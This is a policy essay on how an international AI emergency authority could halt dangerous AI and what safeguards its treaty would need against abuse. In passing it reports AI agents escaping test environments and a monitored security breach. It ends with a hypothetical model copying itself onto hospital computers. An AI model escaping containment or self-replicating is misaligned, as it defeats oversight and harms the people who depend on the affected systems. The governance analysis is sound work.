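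OpenAI also had to decide exactly what to stop. It let some training continue under tighter security and put safety research among the first work to restart. A blanket order to "halt the model" would stop the experiments that might explain what went wrong.

When OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the rule is to pause. This rule is sensible for a company that bears the consequences of its own pauses. It would be much riskier for an international authority, because any member could stop a rival by raising a doubt that nobody could settle in half an hour.

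OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If an authority made such monitoring a condition of restarting, the largest companies could pay for it more easily than smaller competitors.

An outside authority would also depend on the developer to carry out the order. OpenAI can stop its own research within seconds because it controls the machines, but nobody can stop a model that quickly once its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are on thousands of other people's computers.

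### Halting everyone but one

A halt on AI development would most benefit developers who were exempt from it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A selective halt of that length could therefore erase the leader's advantage or, if the leader were exempt, let it pull much further ahead.

The exemption needn't name anyone. It could cover military work, which most current AI rules exclude, or research that the authority considers safe. Miotti's 2023 draft contains a version of this problem. The agency that enforced the ban would also research highly powerful AI, while such research remained illegal for everyone else. It would judge its own work, because it could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

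An emergency authority that relied on incident reports would accidentally exempt developers that fail to detect their own incidents. OpenAI's monitors caught its September breach, and the company disclosed it publicly. A developer that watched its models less closely would have had nothing to report. If the authority halted whichever company had reported the most incidents, it would punish the more open company and let the other continue.

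Anyone seizing power has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In South Korea in 2024, the reluctance of many soldiers helped defeat martial law. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that AI systems that could do these people's work would weaken this check. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems loyal to an organisation's leaders, secret loyalties built into a system, and one small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Besides affecting commercial competition, a halt that exempted one government or company could create that exclusive access, with international approval.

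Wilkinson and colleagues list an AI-enabled coup among the crises that governments should prepare for. A head of government could therefore cite the danger of a coup to justify declaring an emergency that made a coup easier to carry out.

### Taking secrets through inspection

An inspector who copies a model's weights gives his government a finished model that may have been very expensive to train. The theft involves no large training run, so monitoring computing power wouldn't reveal it.

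The powers in the draft by Scher and colleagues would create many opportunities for misuse. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips, and they would learn the methods used in permitted training in order to check that they were approved. Intelligence agencies would help find undeclared chips. The draft lists leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. In an earlier case from arms control, American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover among the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq.

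China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. This objection could be an excuse to avoid scrutiny, but an honest government would also raise it if it expected inspectors to steal its secrets. Inspectors could avoid part of the problem by checking how much computing power a site uses without seeing the model. The technology for doing this reliably is still at an early stage, however, so an authority created soon would have to choose between weak inspections and intrusive ones.

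### Cutting off chips as a sanction

The superintelligence draft would bar countries outside the agreement from owning or operating unsupervised AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to university departments and medium-sized companies as well as the largest laboratories.

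Without the rule against outsiders, one country that refused to join could build what all the others had given up. But the rule also gives the council's leading members control over chips, which every modern economy will need. They could threaten to withhold chips over a trade dispute or a UN vote and cite safety as the reason. Poorer countries would be the most exposed, since many already depend on the United States or China for AI technology.

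National rulers could misuse a cut-off too. Suppose the authority asks a government to suspend a dangerous model, and the government also disconnects the data centre that hosts opposition news sites. It could then tell its citizens that an international order required the disconnection. Governments used the Security Council's counter-terrorism resolution against domestic opponents in a similar way.

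### An emergency with no clear end

The knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI system doesn't disappear, whereas floods recede and epidemics usually fade. If a year of emergency passes without a disaster, the halt may have worked, or there may never have been a danger.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions after years of successful AI safety research, once experts agree that the methods work. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. These concerns are reasonable, but together they would let almost any government argue that it was too soon to lift the restrictions. If the United States and China both had to agree to end them, either could keep them in force by refusing, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block a decision with its veto.

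The restrictions might also have to become tighter every year. Historically, better methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, an authority that wanted to prevent the same level of ability would have to lower its limit on unmonitored chips at the same rate:

| Years after the start | Chips allowed outside monitored facilities |
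|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 |
| 2 | 16 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.8 |
| 3 | 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 |

By the third year, a single advanced chip would exceed the limit, and eventually ordinary computers would too. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers undesirable, which is one reason they would restrict research into better methods instead. Restricting research avoids searching people's homes, but it requires the authorities to track the work of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, possibly for decades.

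### The case for having an authority anyway

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but argue that having no agreement is worse. Without one, they think a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. If those people could control it, they could entrench themselves more securely than any ruler in history.

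This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that power stays dispersed if governments do nothing. It holds only if superintelligence is fairly close and a small group could make it obey. It is also a stronger argument for limiting AI companies in some way than for this particular limit, which would let two governments make the main decisions.

They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. That may well be a sufficient reason to act, but it can't determine which powers to grant, since almost any restriction looks small next to extinction. Hamilton's argument against limiting emergency powers, that the dangers to a nation are infinite, had the same weakness. A reviewer still has to ask how much a particular measure would reduce the risk.

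At present, the leading companies largely judge themselves. OpenAI promises in its safety policy that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This promise is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) points out. By November, OpenAI had rated two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reports, and both were on sale. Selling them doesn't necessarily break the promise, but OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are adequate.

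Even a company that wants to slow down has reason to fear that its competitors won't. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but that getting them to agree may be difficult. An authority that could confirm that everyone had stopped would remove much of that fear. OpenAI now says that pacing AI development will require government intervention and international collaboration as well as joint action by the companies.

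National law can do some of this. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. A court can hear both sides and has no AI company of its own to favour. But a Californian court can't stop a laboratory in China, and a lawsuit filed months after an incident comes too late to help contain it.

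A real danger might also go unanswered. Wilkinson and colleagues find no existing institution well suited to handling a global AI crisis, and they treat the response to COVID-19 as a failure to avoid repeating. Unprepared governments would still act in such a crisis, but they would invent their powers in a hurry, and the strongest states would probably write the rules. So even people who distrust the idea of an AI emergency authority have a reason to help design one.

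Some supporters of strict controls object that an emergency power would come too late. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them, which is more intrusive. A standing limit also gives officials less room to choose whom to stop, because the same threshold applies to everyone. But it restricts people for years over a danger that may not materialise, while a well-drafted emergency power is used only when there is evidence of danger.

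The case for a global authority is strongest for warnings and incident reports, because no single government can collect them from all its rivals. The case is weaker for halting AI, because the country where a data centre stands can usually shut it down faster than an international body can. A global power to halt AI would help most when that country refuses to act. But the authority would have little means of enforcing an order against the United States or China, so it might be able to halt AI only in countries too weak to resist.

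## Drafting safeguards for a global AI emergency authority

In November 2026, American politicians proposed emergency powers over AI without explaining much about how those powers would work. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California's governor wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown. A day later, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an industry article, objects that the summaries of these plans don't specify what evidence would justify a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, add that it is unclear who would use such a power and what they could shut off.

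A global authority's founding treaty would have to settle these questions before a crisis. The table lists twelve clauses for such a treaty. "Published" marks a rule that someone has already proposed for AI, "inferred" marks one that follows from derogation law or the history of emergency powers, and "mixed" marks one that adapts a published idea.

| Clause | Suggested rule | Origin | Cost in speed |
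|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A specific incident, with serious cross-border harm under way or imminent, that national authorities can't or won't contain | Mixed | Hours, to establish the facts |
| Proposer | Two of three independent assessors | Inferred | Hours |
| Decider | The council's chair and two deputies for 48 hours, then the full council | Mixed | Very little at first |
| Permitted measures | A closed list that the authority has rehearsed | Mixed | None, unless the crisis needs something else |
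| Protected core | Elections, courts and the press; no transfer of seized models or data | Mixed | Little |
| Equal treatment | Orders apply to a danger, whoever's model it is in | Inferred | Days, to check other developers |
| Publication | Reasons at once, evidence within seven days | Mixed | Some staff time |
| Expiry | Fourteen days | Mixed | A gap if the council is late |
| Renewal | 9 of 15 votes, then 11, then 12 | Inferred | Time to bargain |
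| Court review | A hearing within 48 hours and a ruling within seven days | Mixed | None while the order stays in force |
| Compensation | Payment for losses from unjustified orders | Inferred | Some hesitation |
| Inquiry | Starts within 60 days of the end | Inferred | None |

### The trigger

A treaty could make the trigger for emergency powers automatic. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a call by scientists from several countries for red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" if it crossed them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss measurements that could trigger a pause. An automatic trigger is fast and hard to manipulate, but it covers only dangers the drafters foresaw. At the other extreme, the treaty could let officials act whenever they see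 a grave danger. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe may lead officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency has occurred.

A drafter can let a crossed red line trigger an assessment but not an emergency. A council could then declare an emergency only if the three conditions in the table were met. These conditions adapt the tests that European judges apply to a public emergency, and they would stop a council from declaring one over a rival's lead in AI or over lost jobs.

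These conditions would also prevent the authority from acting merely because a model still in training might turn out to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would object, but they argue for a permanent limit on training. Governments should adopt such a limit openly as ordinary law, because an emergency declared to enforce it would have no natural end.

### Who proposes an emergency, and on whose evidence

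No one should be able to both propose and declare an emergency, as the World Health Organization's director-general in effect can. If any member state could propose one, a government could keep a foreign competitor under permanent suspicion. The superintelligence treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues deals with a similar risk by capping surprise inspections at twenty a year in each country.

Technical assessors are a better choice, as long as they only make proposals. Chesterman and Hall argue that scientists should supply the evidence but can't settle political questions alone. The council should decide whether to switch off a model that hospitals use, because that is partly a political question.

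The assessors would depend heavily on the companies because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. This makes the burden of proof harder to assign than in derogation law, where the government claiming an emergency usually has the evidence. An AI authority would have to prove its case mostly from company records, and a company might hide its own incident or exaggerate a competitor's.

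The treaty could require developers to preserve their records and hand them over within hours of a request. If a developer refused, the assessors could presume that the missing records were unfavourable, much as European investigators did with the Greek colonels. That presumption should be enough to justify a 48-hour order but not to renew it, because a refusal may have an innocent explanation.

Independent evaluators help only if they can choose what to examine. Bureau of AI observes that a reviewer who sees only what the laboratory selects is external but not independent. It reports that the updated FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would guarantee independent verification organisations embedded access to developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found general agreement at the 2026 summits that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government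 safety institutes.

Some evidence doesn't pass through the developer. Victims have their own network records, and cloud companies can see what runs on their machines. Employees may also come forward. Scher and colleagues propose voiding any confidentiality agreement that stops employees from reporting a violation, and offering them asylum.

### How reliable three assessors would be

Suppose each of three assessors detects 90% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If their errors are independent, the probabilities are:

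| Rule | Real emergencies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor alone | 90% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.9³ = 72.9% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2% | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% |

Requiring two of three assessors to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed emergencies than relying on one assessor. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms but misses more than a quarter of real emergencies.

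If real emergencies are rare, a 2.8% false alarm rate can mean that most proposals are mistaken. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 suspicious incidents are real emergencies. The two-of-three rule would detect about 10 of them and raise about 28 false alarms among the other 990, so roughly three proposals in four would be mistaken. A unanimity rule would detect about 7 emergencies and raise about one false alarm. The two-of-three rule is therefore reasonable for a pause of a few days, which the authority can reverse. For measures that do lasting damage, such as cutting off a country's chips, the treaty should require all three assessors to agree.

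These results depend on the assessors being honest and using different evidence:

| Situation | All three: detected | All three: false alarms | Two of three: detected | Two of three: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors | 72.9% | 0.1% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| One always sounds the alarm | 81% | 1% | 99% | 19% |
| One never sounds the alarm | 0% | 0% | 81% | 1% |
| All three read the same evidence and reach the same conclusion | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

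Under unanimity, a government or company that captures one assessor can block every emergency declaration. Under the two-of-three rule, capturing one assessor raises the false alarm rate from 2.8% to 19%, and capturing two gives complete control of the decision.

Shared evidence does as much damage as corruption. If all three assessors rely on the same company's log, they are no better than one, and if the company has altered the log, all three will be wrong. If they share decisive evidence in only half of cases, the false alarm rate under a unanimity rule still rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

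The treaty should therefore require the assessors to use separate sources as well as be separate people. One could work from the developer's records, another from the networks of victims and cloud companies, and the third from its own tests of the model. A different body should appoint and pay each assessor. This would reduce the overlap in their evidence but not remove it, since only the developer may know what happened inside its own systems.

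### Who decides

The most detailed published rules are in Christoph (2024), *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*. Christoph proposed a UN-linked body to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. The chair of its Executive Council and at least two deputy chairs could order emergency action, and the full council would review it within 48 hours.

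The treaty should make an emergency order lapse after 48 hours unless the council approves it. If the treaty required only a review, a divided council might leave the order in place. The chair and deputies should come from rival groups of countries, so that three allies can't stop a competitor for two days on their own.

Christoph would also let two-thirds of the "available" council members approve emergency measures. If only 10 of 15 members took part, 7 votes would be enough, although two-thirds of the whole council would be 10. A group could exploit this by calling a meeting at short notice. The treaty should require two-thirds of all seats and let members vote remotely.

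Christoph's council would give some seats to private-sector leaders, who could then vote to halt a competitor. Chesterman and Hall want companies to take part in the discussion but not control it, which seems right. Companies can give evidence to the council without voting.

Scher and colleagues propose a two-country council that would have to act by consensus. Neither country could use the council against the other, but each could block action against its own developers, and the two together could act against anyone else.

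### Which measures to allow

Many emergency clauses, including France's, allow any necessary measure. A closed list of permitted measures is safer because a developer or a judge can check an order against it. The list could include suspending a named model or function, disconnecting particular machines, and preserving copies and records for investigators. If the crisis required something else, 12 of the 15 members could approve it, provided it did not breach the protected core.

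Christoph's list includes "emergency patches or controls". This power is risky because a council could order new code added to every copy of a widely used model, and whoever wrote the code could give themselves hidden control. The developer should write any patch and install it only after the assessors have inspected it.

The authority also needs to know that its measures work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials couldn't quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system. The officials might not know where the system was running. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

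*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise et al., 2026) describes ways to build a shutdown mechanism into each layer of the hardware and software that AI depends on. It notes that refineries and chemical plants already have standard emergency shutdown systems. An AI authority could require regular drills and remove any measure that repeatedly failed them. An order that nobody can carry out quickly can still do harm, because governments may resort to a cruder measure, such as disconnecting a whole data centre.

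### The protected core

The human rights treaties leave most political rights open to suspension, so copying their lists wouldn't prevent entrenchment. The authority's treaty should contain its own core that no vote could override:

- No order may postpone an election, close a court or parliament, or restrict reporting. No government may cite an order as a reason for doing so.
- If courts, election officials or news organisations depend on a model that the authority halts, they must be the first to get a replacement service.
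- Nobody may transfer a seized model, its code or its data to any member state or company.
- Nobody may amend the treaty, change the council's membership or extend an official's term during an emergency.

The ban on amendments follows the rule in Portugal's constitution. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its members, so the two most powerful countries could rewrite everyone's safeguards during a crisis.

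The ban on transfers has no close equivalent in derogation law, because a detained person, unlike a model, can't be copied and used by another government. The ban matters because securing a model's weights against theft also leaves the government holding the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) advised the American government to halt a dangerous system and secure its weights within 48 hours, and said that the government would probably go on to nationalise AI development.

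Scher and colleagues' published draft includes some of the needed safeguards. Inspectors may not remove data from a training site, and countries get no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. But developers must give the technical body copies of a model in training if it asks, and the body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a copy of a model counts as information, both countries would receive models they didn't train, even if the owner objects.

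A stricter clause would keep the model under seal on the developer's premises. No one could run it without the consent of the developer, the assessors and the tribunal that reviews the authority's orders. If the developer were the danger, the tribunal could move the sealed model to a neutral site. Investigators would have to travel to the model, which might delay them by a day or two.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that an "Off Switch", the means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI worldwide, carries relatively little risk of authoritarian control. This is plausible if the authority can only switch things off, but much less so if it or one of its members can keep what it has switched off.

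### Equal treatment of developers

Governments already act against individual developers. According to PYMNTS, the Trump administration cited national security in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to cut off international access to its most powerful new models. The government may have had good reasons to single out one company, but an equal-treatment rule would have required it to explain why other companies' similar models could stay available.

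An emergency order should describe a dangerous capability or fault and cover every system that has it, including military systems and those of council members. If only one developer has had an incident, the order can stop that developer's model first and give other developers 72 hours to show that their models don't share the fault. Any exemption should come with published reasons and end with the emergency.

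This clause has support in derogation law, from the judgment against Britain for detaining only foreign terrorism suspects. But Britain could also have satisfied the rule by detaining British suspects too. Similarly, a council that wanted to hurt one company could comply with the clause by halting a whole class of models that only that company relied on. The tribunal would therefore have to look at an order's effects as well as its wording.

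Military systems would be the hardest to include. Governments would refuse to let foreign inspectors near them, and a treaty that required such inspections might attract no major members. If the drafters have to exempt military systems, they should at least write the exemption into the treaty, so that a council can't invent a wider one during a crisis.

### Publishing the reasons

The best published model for these safeguards is in a proposal by Scher and colleagues that would let countries, as a last resort, sabotage or even bomb facilities that were about to produce superintelligence. A country that did so would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, either at the start or as soon as security allowed.

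An emergency authority should publish the same information with every order, along with any assessor's dissent, and should publish the evidence within seven days. Because technical details of a fault might help attackers exploit it, the authority could withhold those details until developers had repaired the fault, but it would have to show the details to the tribunal immediately.

This clause makes it harder for an authority to keep changing the purpose of an emergency, as El Salvador's assembly has done. The tribunal needs the power to act even if the authority fails to publish. The Human Rights Committee takes this approach to derogations, holding that its duty to monitor a state doesn't depend on whether the state has sent a notice.

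### Expiry and renewal

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can tighten the limits on AI immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. But the technical body can pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour "until it deems it safe", with no expiry date. Every emergency order, including a pause, should have one.

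A fourteen-day order would be long enough to investigate most incidents and short enough that a mistake shouldn't ruin a developer. The order might lapse while the danger continued, so the council should vote on renewal a few days before the deadline.

The council could require a larger majority for each successive renewal, as Ackerman proposed for national legislatures. Suppose the council has 15 members with one vote each and no vetoes. Seven belong to a bloc that wants to prolong the emergency, four belong to a rival bloc that wants to end it, and four are unaligned.

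| Threshold | Votes to renew | What the bloc of seven needs | Who can end the emergency by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8 | One unaligned member | The rivals and all four unaligned members |
| 60% | 9 | Two unaligned members | The rivals and three unaligned members |
| 70% | 11 | All four unaligned members | The rivals and one unaligned member |
| 80% | 12 | All four unaligned members and one rival | The rivals alone |

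The bloc of seven can declare an emergency fairly easily but can't keep it in force for long without persuading its opponents. By the last stage, however, four countries can end the declaration even if the emergency is real.

The treaty's default matters even more than its threshold, because the results reverse if an emergency continues until the council votes to end it. With an 80% threshold, four members could then prolong the emergency forever. The bloc of seven could do so at any threshold above a simple majority, because ending the emergency would take at least nine votes and there are only eight other members.

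The United States and China might refuse to join without vetoes. If the other countries had to grant them, a veto over declaring or renewing an emergency would be much safer than a veto over ending one, because it couldn't be used to make restrictions permanent. Either country could still use it to shield its own developers, but the others may have to accept that to get both into the treaty.

### Courts, compensation and inquiries

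Christoph proposes a nine-judge tribunal that would hear urgent safety disputes within 48 hours, far faster than the European Court of Human Rights. But the tribunal would need a two-thirds majority, or six judges, to decide a case. If an order stayed in force until the tribunal annulled it, four judges could keep an unlawful order in force even if the other five voted to annul it.

The treaty should make a challenged emergency order lapse unless five tribunal judges uphold it within seven days of the challenge. Developers, their customers and member states should all be able to bring a case. The order would stay in force during the review, so the review wouldn't slow down the response. The treaty should require national courts to treat an annulled order as void, because neither the authority nor the tribunal has its own police. The council that issues the orders shouldn't choose the judges.

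An authority has a reason to be careful if it must compensate the people it harms. But international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN rejected the victims' claims, and American courts upheld its immunity. National law can be more generous. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 requires the government to pay reasonable compensation for losses caused by emergency measures, even when the measures were lawful.

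Such a broad rule could bankrupt an AI authority, since halting a popular model for a week might cost its users billions of dollars. It could also make officials too nervous to act. A compromise would be to pay only for losses from orders that the tribunal annuls, or that the council prolongs after at least two assessors report that the danger is over. A developer whose own negligence caused the incident should receive nothing, but its customers might still have a claim.

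The Canadian act also requires an inquiry, which must begin within 60 days of the end of an emergency and report to Parliament within 360 days. After the government used the act against protesting truckers in February 2022, the inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal threshold, but a federal judge decided in January 2024 that it had not. The disagreement is a good reason to have both an inquiry and court review, because an inquiry can explain how officials made their decisions, while a court can rule on whether they broke the law. The Canadian government chose the head of the inquiry into its own conduct, and an AI treaty shouldn't allow the council to do the same.

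### An invented incident

Suppose a company called Alder has a model that manages deliveries for thousands of customers. On the morning of day 1, the model starts copying itself onto hospital computers in four countries, and appointment systems fail. Alder stops the copies on its own machines within minutes but can't reach the others.

By late afternoon, two of the three assessors agree the trigger has been met. One used the hospitals' network records, and the other reproduced the fault in its own tests. The third, working from Alder's records, thinks the company has contained the problem. Under a unanimity rule, that dissent would have blocked the proposal. The chair and two deputies order the owners of the affected machines to disconnect them, and tell Alder to suspend the model. Developers whose models use the same faulty component have 72 hours to check them. On day 3 the council approves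 the order by 13 votes to 2, and it runs until day 17.

Birch, a competitor of Alder, finds the same fault in its own model and has to stop the model. It repairs the fault and restarts on day 10. Without the clause on equal treatment, Birch could have kept selling its faulty model while Alder's was suspended.

On day 6, Birch's home country asks the council to send Alder's weights to a government laboratory for analysis. Its bloc of seven gains one more supporter, and the motion passes with 8 votes. Alder goes to the tribunal, which hears the case within 48 hours and annuls the decision because the protected core forbids the transfer regardless of the vote. The assessors examine the model at Alder's site instead. The clause works here partly because the weights never left the building, since no judgment could have recovered them once the laboratory had copied them.

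By day 15, Alder has repaired its model and the assessors report that the danger is over, although a few inactive copies remain on old machines. The bloc of seven still wants to extend the suspension, and on day 17 it gets exactly the 9 votes it needs. Alder challenges the renewal, but five of the nine judges uphold it because the copies might restart. On day 31 the bloc needs 11 votes, gets 9 again, and the emergency expires. The rising threshold ends the abuse, but only after Alder has lost two extra weeks to a competitor, for which it can claim compensation.

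Another abuse succeeds. On day 12, eight days before a national election, the government of a fifth country disconnects a data centre that hosts the main opposition news site and tells the public that the international order requires it. The authority publishes its list of affected machines the same afternoon, and the data centre isn't on it. The site's owners take the list to a national court, but the judges, most of whom the government appointed, postpone the hearing until after the vote.

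The protected core clearly forbids what the government did, but the authority can't reconnect the data centre or delay the election until the site is back. The site returns on day 21, the day after the government wins the election. The inquiry's report later names the officials responsible, who are still in office.
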